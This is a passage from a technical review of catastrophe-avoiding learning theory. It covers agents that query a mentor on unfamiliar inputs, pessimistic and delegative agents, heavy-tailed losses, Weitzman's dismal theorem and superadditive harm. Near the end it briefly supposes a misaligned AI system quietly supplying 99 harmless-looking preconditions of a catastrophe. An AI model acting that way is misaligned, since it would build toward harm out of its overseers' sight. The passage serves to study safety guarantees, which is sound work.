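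The impossible problem above satisfies local generalization, so the theory needs a second assumption. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows, and the class must be simple enough to learn. One of two conditions is sufficient:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner when some policy in the class is always right.
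- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the policies can assign actions in every possible combination. Smoothed inputs come from distributions that never give any region more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution.

A simple class of policies shows the difference. Each policy operates on a patient if a test result between 0 and 1 is above some cutoff. The VC dimension is 1, because no policy operates on a patient with a lower result but not on one with a higher result. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose a result in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. Smoothing prevents this because the adversary can no longer aim at ever narrower ranges.

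These conditions make ordinary online learning possible. In the impossible problem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows with T. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without local generalization, catastrophe is unavoidable even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs. It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the exact inputs.

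### Following Hedge and asking about the unfamiliar

The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard online learning method that gives every policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that make mistakes. For two actions it works as follows:

1. The agent replaces the policy class with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight.
2. In each round, with a fixed probability, it makes a routine query. It then lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor and adopts one that makes the fewest errors on this input.
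3. In the other rounds it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. In either case, the policy proposes an action.
4. The agent searches its records for the most similar input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If even that input is further away than a set distance r, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
5. If a recorded input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

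Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how much each one can raise the chance of catastrophe. Without the check, Hedge might make just as few mistakes, but any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the agent takes an action that the mentor would not have taken. Because the action passed the check, the mentor must have chosen it for some input within distance r. By local generalization, the mistake adds at most Lr to the chance of catastrophe. Total regret is therefore roughly the number of mistakes times Lr.

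It is harder to show that the similarity check does not trigger too many queries. Only a limited number of inputs at least r apart can fit in a given space, but recorded inputs can be closer than that. For example, the agent may propose one action, learn that the mentor prefers the other, then make the same wrong proposal for an almost identical input and have to ask again. Plaut and colleagues count such cases as mistakes by Hedge, whose number the proof has already limited.

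The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every kind of harm that fits local generalization, so the designers don't have to define catastrophe in advance.

### How safe, and how many questions

For inputs with n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The later work on irreversible dynamics uses a different default learner, which changes these orders to T^(−1/(2n+2)) and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The next table applies both sets of formulas to T = 1,000,000 rounds.

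| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a routine query | 10% | 72% |
| Largest distance that counts as familiar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret, later version | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Queries, later version | 32,000 | 534,000 |

In one dimension, the agent asks for help in a tenth of the rounds and is almost as safe as the mentor. With ten dimensions, it asks in most rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe may still be only 60% of the mentor's. Familiar inputs are so sparse that the agent has to rely on one 0.27 away, where one mistake can do great harm. It would need 10⁴² rounds to match the one-dimensional figures for both regret and the share of rounds in which it asks.

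The logarithm makes the original regret bound even weaker. At T = 1,000,000 it is about 14, which raises the bound to 0.14 in one dimension and to about 7 in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound rises with T until T reaches about 1.3 billion, and it falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10⁴¹ rounds. The algorithm may do better than this bound.

Subconstant regret also depends on knowing T. If the mentor's policy is optimal, no round can reduce the total regret, so longer runs have lower regret only because an agent that expects a longer run is more careful from the start. For an unknown T, Plaut and colleagues suggest the standard "doubling trick", in which the agent plans for a short run, then for one twice as long, and so on. The regret from the early phases remains, so over an unlimited run the total can stay below a constant but cannot go to zero. A longer first phase would make that constant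 smaller.

### Earning reward in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. The work on irreversible dynamics extends the theory to MDPs in which the agent cannot get back from some states and nobody resets it. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and then follow their own paths. An agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

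Plaut and colleagues prove their result through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. They start with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer in every round. They then let it see the answer in only about k randomly chosen rounds, which multiplies its bound on mistakes by up to T/k.
2. They add the similarity check, so that the learner asks for help in unfamiliar states. The regret for catastrophe is then at most Lr times the number of mistakes.
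3. They show that the same algorithm, without any changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its reward regret is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophe.

The first reduction needs a learner with a mistake bound smaller than the typical order √T, which would be too large for the final result. The known class contains the mentor's policy, which predicts every answer correctly. With full feedback, the number of mistakes can therefore be as low as the class's Littlestone dimension, however long the run.

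In the third reduction, a wrong action can reduce the agent's reward in two ways. It may yield less reward immediately, or it may lead to a worse state than the mentor's action would have. The proof treats the second possibility like a catastrophe and uses local generalization to limit its probability. This assumes that borrowing the mentor's action from a similar state has a similar effect on the agent's next state.

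The reward guarantee is sublinear and not subconstant because an agent diverted to a worse state can lose up to 1 in every remaining round. The total chance of being diverted goes to zero as T grows, but the bound on expected regret still rises. With one dimension and T = 1,000,000, the chance is about 0.03 and the possible loss is about 1,000,000, so the bound is about 32,000. With T = 10¹², the chance falls to 0.001, but the bound rises to a billion.

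Average regret falls from 0.03 to 0.001 between these two runs because the chance of a disaster falls. But with policy B's rare losses of 1,000, a longer run makes disaster more likely and leaves average regret unchanged. A sublinear bound on reward is therefore much more reassuring when it comes with a subconstant bound on irreparable mistakes.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theory learns to do about as well as its mentor, whereas an agent using Kosoy's earlier method, delegative reinforcement learning, can do better than its advisor. The advisor only has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. An advisor that chooses at random among the safe actions meets both conditions.

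The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave. It then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a fixed interval follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
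3. If not, it delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from the result.
4. It discards any hypothesis with a probability below a threshold.

Let γ be the discount factor and h = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of a run. Kosoy proves that total regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4), so the agent needs help on a smaller fraction of steps as runs get longer.

The main limitation is that the bound on average regret grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor who takes an optimal action 10% of the time and all other constants set to 1, the bound is about 2.6 at h = 1,000,000. Average regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until h reaches about 46 million. With 100 hypotheses, h has to reach about 9 × 10¹³. The method also requires a finite number of states, but a real-world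 system may never encounter exactly the same state twice.

### Pessimism about unknown events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every computable world. Their agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they account for a share β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses. At β = 95%, it ignores only the least probable hypotheses, which together hold at most 5% of its belief.

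The agent asks its mentor for help when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious policy. To decide, it draws one hypothesis about the world and another about the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. It asks for help if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

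Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The argument is simple:

1. For any event E, imagine a copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens.
2. Until E happens, the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the true world, so no evidence can count against it.
3. If β is high enough, the copy is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

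The probability that the agent breaks this rule is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true hypothesis and c is the initial probability of the copy relative to it. If both are 0.001, a 1% limit requires β = 99.999999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the probability of the true hypothesis and so reduce the pessimism required.

Designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. E only has to be simple enough for a program of limited complexity to detect. The rule applies to harmless new events as well as to disasters, but the agent can still improve on its mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

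The agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and its rate of queries goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long either takes. They also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the situation the agent has already reached, so the protection from traps comes from the rule about new events rather than from this comparison. The agent's calculations are impossible to carry out in general, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

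### Testing risky choices before making them

A bandit learner can also mix tests with real decisions, so it doesn't need the separate training phase in *Online Learning 2*. Each option has a reward between 0 and 1 and a chance C of catastrophe. Its score is the reward minus C/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance and might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. The learner observes the reward and risk of its choice only in test rounds, and its choice takes effect only in real rounds.

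An ordinary regret bound for these scores would be proportional to 1/τ and therefore useless. The learner instead tests more often when the risk is higher, with a probability of at least C/(zτ) for each choice, up to a maximum of 1, where z is a limit that the designer sets. A choice with a risk above zτ is always tested and so never takes effect. Regret and the number of tests are both of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 for 1,000,000 rounds, regardless of τ.

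At least one option must carry no risk. The definition of the score then implies that the total chance of catastrophe is at most τ times the sum of T and the regret. With τ = 10⁻¹² and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this bound is about one in a million.

The learner has to decide how often to test before it knows C. To do this, it needs advance estimates that are never too low and whose sum is too high by at most a constant factor. Producing such estimates would already require solving much of the problem. The mentor-based methods don't need them because they assume that someone knows what to do, even if nobody can say how dangerous the alternatives are.

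### When the mentor is unsafe

A guarantee of doing almost as well as the mentor gives little protection if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through a million decisions without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. To keep the total risk over those decisions below 1%, the mentor's risk per decision would have to average no more than about one in 100 million.

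Plaut and colleagues accept this. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a real overseer could be that safe.

Kosoy's condition is more fragile because it allows the advisor no fatal actions. The algorithm treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, however rarely. If an advisor makes a fatal mistake once in a billion decisions, the agent could treat that action as safe and take it whenever it looks useful. But delegation can tolerate some weakness in the advisor. In a variant for catastrophes that are already looming, the advisor may lose some long-term value until someone removes the danger. The agent can then prevent a disaster that the advisor alone would almost certainly fail to prevent.

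Cohen and Hutter give a reason to prefer mentors who act over supervisors who only watch and intervene. A supervisor might not recognise in time that a complicated sequence of actions is leading to disaster, whereas the same person, acting as a mentor, might never come up with that sequence.

### When the agent cannot tell what is familiar

The similarity check works only if it measures the right kind of similarity. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at exactly 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are similar in size but not in risk. An agent that compared sizes would confidently apply what it knew about one spot to the other when it should ask for help.

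Plaut and colleagues reply that a better representation of the X-rays would place these two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to know how far the current input is from the nearest relevant one in its records, not the representation itself or the value of L. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than building a full representation. That seems right, but the proof still requires exact distances. In their work on MDPs, they acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

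Existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs might be good enough in practice. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have widely studied how to detect such inputs in tasks such as image classification, but have studied this less for AI agents, where the safety risks are greatest. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) examines whether agents that learned the wrong goal in training do better when they can ask for help when uncertain. It concludes "mostly yes", although the methods have substantial weaknesses.

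*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) tests a related approach on real question-answering data, using language models that represent each text as a list of numbers. A setting controls how readily the system guesses instead of asking a person. The task is ordinary classification, where a wrong guess is not a catastrophe, so the tests show that such systems can run on realistic data, but not that their judgements of similarity are reliable enough for high stakes.

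### When inputs have many dimensions

The number of cases needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each side of a square into ten parts gives 100 cells, but doing the same in ten dimensions gives 10 billion. An agent that treats only nearby inputs as familiar has to ask about a large share of these cells.

Language models' text representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the original formula gives a query in about 99.7% of the first 1,000,000 rounds. The number of queries still grows sublinearly, but the agent is far from self-sufficient over that period. Real inputs may vary in far fewer ways than their representations allow, which would reduce the number of queries, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

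Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent a set of earlier examples, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions. Records of a mentor's past decisions could provide these examples but would probably contain few of the unusual situations where help matters most.

Computation is a further obstacle. The original algorithm updates a weight for every policy on its list, and for smoothed inputs the bound on the list's length is (41/ε)^d, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the permitted approximation error. With d = 10 and the ε of 0.0001 used for the one-dimensional example, the bound is about 10⁵⁶ policies. More efficient methods exist for ordinary online learning, and Plaut and colleagues are optimistic about adapting them.

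## Heavy-tailed losses

The guarantees that rely on a mentor limit the chance of a catastrophe, whatever its size. CVaR, caps on expected harm and ordinary regret all depend on how large a loss can be, and most theorems about them assume a known maximum. But some losses have no maximum, or one so large that nobody can estimate it.

### The tail index

The standard model of a heavy-tailed loss is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1, the chance of a loss greater than x is x^(−a) for every x above 1, where a is the tail index. The tail index controls how quickly large losses become rare. If a = 2, a loss above 1,000 is 100 times less likely than a loss above 100, but if a = 1 it is only ten times less likely. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, and the mean only if a is above 1.

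The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is α^(−1/a). Beyond any threshold, the tail has the same shape as the whole distribution on a larger scale. For example, a loss that exceeds the threshold has a 2^(−a) chance of being more than twice as large as the threshold, wherever the threshold is. The mean loss beyond a threshold is therefore always the same multiple of it, and for a above 1

CVaR = a/(a − 1) × VaR.

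At the worst 1%, a = 2 gives a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 20. With a = 1.1, the VaR is 66 and the CVaR is about 724. With a = 1, the VaR is 100, but the CVaR is infinite, as it is for every lower a. For a normally distributed loss with a mean of zero, the CVaR at this level is only 1.15 times the VaR.

A finite CVaR may still be almost impossible to estimate. When a = 1.1, about two thirds of the CVaR at 1% comes from losses above 4,300, and a sample of 10,000 losses contains on average one loss that large. Averaging the worst 100 losses in such a sample will usually give a figure well below the true CVaR, and occasionally one far above it.

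### What a cap on the loss does

A designer can make every CVaR finite by assuming a maximum loss, or cap. The next table gives the CVaR at 1% when every loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | Cap of 1 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 473 | 598 | 661 | 724 |
| 1 | 1,021 | 1,712 | 2,403 | Infinite |
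| 0.5 | 190,000 | 6.3 million | 200 million | Infinite |

With a tail index of 2, the cap makes no visible difference to the CVaR. With an index of 0.5, raising the cap a thousandfold raises the CVaR about thirtyfold. Data on ordinary losses give no information about where the cap should be, so at this index the CVaR mostly reflects the designer's guess about the worst case.

If losses are not capped, two policies can both have an infinite score, and the score then cannot rank them. Suppose one policy incurs a Pareto loss with tail index a = 1 on every decision, and another does so on one decision in a million. The first is far more dangerous, but both have an infinite CVaR. A limit on expected harm, as in constrained MDPs, rules out both. The entropic measure, which averages exponentials of the loss, is infinite for every Pareto loss, whatever its tail index.

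### Bandits with heavy tails

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi began the study of bandits whose rewards can be extreme in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012). They assume only that the mean of |X|^(1+ε) is at most a known number u, where X is the reward and ε lies between 0 and 1. If ε = 1, the variance is finite. A Pareto distribution meets the condition if 1 + ε is below its tail index, so for an index of 1.1, ε must be below 0.1.

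The best achievable worst-case regret is then of order T^(1/(1+ε)), up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000,000 decisions, this is 1,000 at ε = 1, 10,000 at ε = 0.5 and about 285,000 at ε = 0.1. A finite variance (ε = 1) is therefore enough to match the √T rate for bounded rewards, a result that Bubeck and colleagues found surprising. As ε falls below 1, learning soon becomes very slow.

The lower bound uses arms whose reward is almost always zero. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 between the means, one arm gives a reward of about 9.8 million with a chance of one in 49 million, and the other gives the same reward half as often. A learner that plays the better arm a million times has a 98% chance of seeing only zeros, in which case it can't tell which arm is better. The same construction works for losses.

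Later work found the same dependence on T in harder problems. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, prove it for losses that an adversary chooses. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove it for options described by a list of features, where the regret bound also grows with the number of features.

### Averages that ignore the extremes

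An ordinary average is a poor guide to a heavy-tailed mean because one extreme observation can dominate it. Bubeck and colleagues replace it with estimates that resist extremes. Two of them are simple:

- The *truncated mean* counts an observation as zero if its size exceeds a threshold. For the t-th observation the threshold is (ut/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), where δ is the accepted chance of error, so the estimate admits larger values as data accumulate.
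- The *median of means* divides the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme value spoils only the block that contains it. For δ = 1% there are 37 blocks.

With either estimate, the margin of error after n observations shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)). Halving the margin takes four times as much data at ε = 1, but 2,048 times as much at ε = 0.1.

These methods discount the observations that matter most for a safety criterion. Policy B, which loses 1,000 with a chance of 0.00001 per decision, has a mean squared loss of 10. With u = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the truncated mean counts every loss of 1,000 as zero until about the 460,000th decision. The median of means typically stays at zero until about half of the blocks contain a loss, which takes about 2.6 million decisions.

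Both estimates suit their purpose. B's mean loss is only 0.01 per decision, and the margin of error allows for the discarded losses. But a designer who used these estimates to look for dangerous options would discard the main evidence that B is dangerous.

Even these methods fail if the mean does not exist. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) offers a "mean of medians", which takes the median within each block and then averages the medians. Tajdini and colleagues note that median-based methods like this one assume symmetric noise. Huge losses would then have to be as likely as equally huge gains, which is implausible for catastrophes.

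### When nobody knows how heavy the tail is

The thresholds and margins above require values for ε and u, which describe the rarest events. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) analyzes how much regret increases when these values are unknown. The next table shows the order of worst-case regret over 1,000,000 decisions, leaving out logarithms, the number of arms and the scale u.

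| ε | Both known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 46,400 |
| 0.1 | 285,000 | 316,000 | 433,000 |

Regret grows as T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)) when the learner knows only ε and as T^((3+ε)/(3(1+ε))) when it knows neither. No algorithm can improve on the first rate. A learner can improve on the second at lower values of ε only by accepting a worse rate at ε = 1. Genalti and Metelli also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all values of ε.

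The algorithm plays the arms in turn for a fixed number of rounds, calculates the median of means for each arm, and then plays only the arm with the best result. With two arms and 1,000,000 decisions, this trial period lasts about 13,300 rounds. It has to be long because an arm that usually gives small rewards might, on rare occasions, give an enormous one.

This remedy is dangerous when losses represent harm. An arm that looks harmless might carry a rare and enormous loss, and the learner can discover this only by playing the arm and sometimes suffering the loss. Liaw and Plaut point out that heavy-tailed bandit theory still permits exploration that ignores risk, because each arm's mean is finite and so the expected loss from a single trial is too.

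### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut drop that protection. In their model, rewards are at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent has no mentor to ask. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either commits, which means following an existing policy and observing a noisy reward, or abstains, which always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

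The distance of x from the origin measures how unfamiliar the input is. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret compares the agent with the better choice in each round.

The first of the two impossibility results shows that caution is necessary. Suppose the mean distance of the inputs is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, and the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance. An agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret in that round, because its expected regret is at least L × (mean distance) − 1. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first, or committing only with some constant probability, does not help. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every arm.

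The second result shows that caution can't always keep regret low. Suppose every input is at distance T, where T is also the number of rounds. In one world committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. The agent can't distinguish them without committing at least once. If L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment adds 999 to regret in the bad world, while never committing leads to a regret of 1,000 in the good one. Either way, regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the worlds.

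Between these extremes, the agent can learn from inputs that are only moderately unfamiliar. For inputs with n dimensions, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside the region, the agent abstains.
3. If it falls inside, the agent takes the average reward so far in that cube and adds a margin for noise and for variation within the cube. If the total is negative, committing there is almost certainly harmful, so the agent abstains.
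4. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

With T = 500,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 13, so the mean loss from a single commitment can't be much above 13, however extreme the inputs are. Expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise. The second term is the cost of abstaining outside the trusted region. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but only just. For one dimension, with L + σ² and the hidden constant set to 1, the first term alone exceeds T until T is about 25 million. Until then, the bound is worse than the one for an agent that always abstains, which can never lose more than 1 per round. With Cauchy inputs, the agent also abstains on about 5% of inputs at T = 500,000 simply because they are too far away. Halving that share would take roughly the square of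 that many rounds.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs, up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. They compared their cautious algorithm with a standard one, Lipschitz UCB1, and with agents that always commit or always abstain. The inputs were either normal or Cauchy, and the reward for committing was either a constant 1 or 1 − |x|, where x is the input. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. UCB1 did well with normal inputs, even when the reward was 1 − |x|, because very distant inputs were too rare to matter. It also did well with Cauchy inputs and a constant reward, but had enormous regret with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|.

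These simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test whether real tasks meet those assumptions. The agent has to know L, and a reward that drops suddenly at some boundary has no finite L. Abstaining also has to be safe, and a car in moving traffic can't always abstain safely. Another limitation, which Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, is that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. Any given loss is small relative to a long enough run, so the trusted region grows with T.

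### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a wider dispute about whether expected values can guide choice at all when tails are fat. It began with Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), in which he asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people might be then, because an extra unit is worth more to those who have little.

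Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. In Weitzman's model an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often set at 2. The argument has three steps:

1. If the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known spread, very low values of C are so unlikely that the expected worth of an extra unit is finite.
2. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that remain plausible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has power-law tails.
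3. As the logarithm of C falls, its probability now shrinks only as a power, while the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially. The expected worth is therefore infinite.

More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law with any finite amount of data. Weitzman argues that disasters are too rare for us to determine from experience how likely they are.

He removed the infinity by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derived from the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. If η = 2 and that rate is 100 times current consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If the rate is 1,000 times current consumption, the floor is about 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about 1,000,000 times as much. The "dismal theorem"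 is that the expected worth of a future unit grows without limit as this rate increases. That worth is finite for any chosen rate, but nobody knows the right rate, which is the same problem as with the capped CVaR.

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in 2009 that the theorem's conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed several objections:

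- **The preferences are unrealistic.** If the harm of zero consumption is infinite, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth is 10⁻²⁰. No society behaves like this. Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe has the same implication.
- **Physical limits may exist.** Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit removes the infinity.
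- **The theorem contains no policies.** If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes add the same loss to every option and should not affect the choice.
- **Fat tails are not sufficient.** The infinity also requires strong enough aversion to risk.

Nordhaus tested the last point on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He calculated that an index of 3 would produce an infinity only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. This seems too reassuring, because his estimates appear to describe the chance of falling below a given level, in which case the infinity arises once η reaches the index itself. The index of 2.4 for the worst declines has a standard error of 0.75, so it is not clearly above the usual η of 2.

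Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that his core ideas did not depend on one mathematical form. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's climate models used the same kind of utility function, so if it is unreliable in extreme conditions, the models' results are too. Weitzman also criticised the usual practice of estimating damage from small temperature rises and extending the curve to large ones, because many curves fit the small rises equally well but give very different damage for large ones. The exchange continued in a 2011 symposium that included articles by Weitzman (2011), Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck.

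The two economists disagree less than the theorem's name suggests. Nordhaus is right that an infinite expectation needs special assumptions, but imposing a limit to remove it can make the result depend on that arbitrary limit, as Weitzman argues. Nordhaus also gives a practical test for this dependence. Suppose planners are deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. They can calculate the distance using the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the recommended distance levels off, expected values are a usable guide. If it keeps growing, the recommendation depends mainly on where the planners stop.

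### Which criteria stay well defined

CVaR passes this test only if the tail index is well above 1. If the index is only slightly above 1, CVaR is finite but very hard to estimate. If it is 1 or below, CVaR is infinite or, when losses are capped, determined mostly by the cap. Applying CVaR to the total loss over a run does not help, because a total that includes a loss with an infinite mean also has an infinite mean.

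Strict priority stays well defined because it ranks policies only by their chance of catastrophe, but its problem with near-ties remains. Huemer's remedy is to give the catastrophe a finite weight W. This is hard to apply when the size of the catastrophe is heavy-tailed, because nobody can estimate W. If the mean size is infinite, the remedy becomes strict priority again.

A budget for the chance of catastrophe avoids both problems. That chance always lies between 0 and 1, and the union bound applies however large the losses are. The designer has to decide where recovery becomes impossible, but doesn't have to estimate how bad the outcomes beyond that point might be. The drawback, as with policy C, is that a single budget treats all those outcomes alike.

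The tail index still affects the chance of crossing the threshold, but much less than it affects CVaR. Suppose records show that one loss in 1,000 exceeds 1,000, and a catastrophe is a loss above 1,000,000. If the tail index beyond the records is 1.1, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 in a million per decision. If it is 0.9, the chance is about 2 in a million. CVaR is finite in the first case and infinite in the second, but the probabilities differ only by a factor of four. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.5% in the first case and 2% in the second, so only the first is within a 1% budget. A designer can cover an error of that size with a safety margin, but the margin has to grow with the distance between the records and the threshold. If the threshold is a million times the largest well-documented loss, the same uncertainty about the index changes the probability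 by a factor of 16.

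## Harms that add up to more than their parts

Harm is superadditive when errors together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Many ordinary errors can then ruin a run, as one extreme outcome can when losses are heavy-tailed. Regret is a sum of losses, so a bound on it limits superadditive harm only if the losses already reflect how errors combine.

### Harm as a power of the number of errors

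Suppose each error costs 1 unit of loss and the reference policy makes no errors. Regret is then the number of errors, N. A regret bound of √T allows up to 1,000 errors over T = 1,000,000 decisions. If harm is N², perhaps because every pair of errors interacts, 1,000 errors do 1,000,000 units of harm, an average of 1 per decision. The next table gives the average harm per decision for a learner that makes √T errors.

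| Harm from N errors | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| N^1.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| N² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In general, if regret grows as T^a and harm as N^b, average harm tends to zero only if a × b is below 1. A learner whose error count grows as ln T meets this condition for every b, as long as the count in each run stays close to its mean.

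Most regret bounds do not limit harm that grows faster than the number of errors, because they limit only the expected number of errors. If harm is the square of the number of errors, expected harm is the square of the mean number of errors plus the variance. One learner might always make 100 errors, while another makes none in 99% of runs and 10,000 in the rest. Both have an expected regret of 100, but the first does 10,000 units of harm and the second does 1,000,000 on average. Bandit algorithms that minimise expected regret can behave like the second learner, since their expected squared regret can grow about as fast as the number of rounds, T.

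A bound that holds with high probability helps only if the probability of failure is tiny. If N is at most n with probability 1 − δ, expected squared harm is at most n² + δT². The second term stays below T only if δ is below 1/T, which is one in a million for 1,000,000 decisions.

### Christiano's accounting

Christiano's low-stakes argument does take account of how errors combine. It charges each decision for the fall in expected utility that the decision causes, assuming that an aligned system makes all later decisions. These charges add up exactly to total regret:

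1. At step t, the charge is Uₜ(aligned output) − Uₜ(actual output).
2. Uₜ₊₁(aligned output) equals Uₜ(actual output), because both describe the actual decisions up to step t followed by aligned ones.
3. Each charge therefore starts from the level where the previous one ended, and the intermediate terms cancel.
4. What remains is the expected utility of a fully aligned run minus the utility of the actual run.

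This telescoping sum works even when harm is not additive. If harm is the square of the number of errors, the first three errors incur charges of 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3² = 9.

The same problem affects ρ, the maximum harm from a single error. In a run with √T errors, the last error adds about 2√T units of harm, so ρ must be at least that large. The low-stakes bound is proportional to ρ√T, so it allows about 2T units of harm in total, and its average over T does not vanish either.

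### A catastrophe with 100 preconditions

Suppose that the catastrophe with 100 individually harmless preconditions would reduce utility by 1,000,000. After a misaligned system has supplied 99 of them, expected utility has not fallen, because an aligned successor would never supply the last. The loss is therefore zero for each of the first 99 preconditions and 1,000,000 for the hundredth. The total is correct, but ρ is also 1,000,000, so the low-stakes bound rules nothing out.

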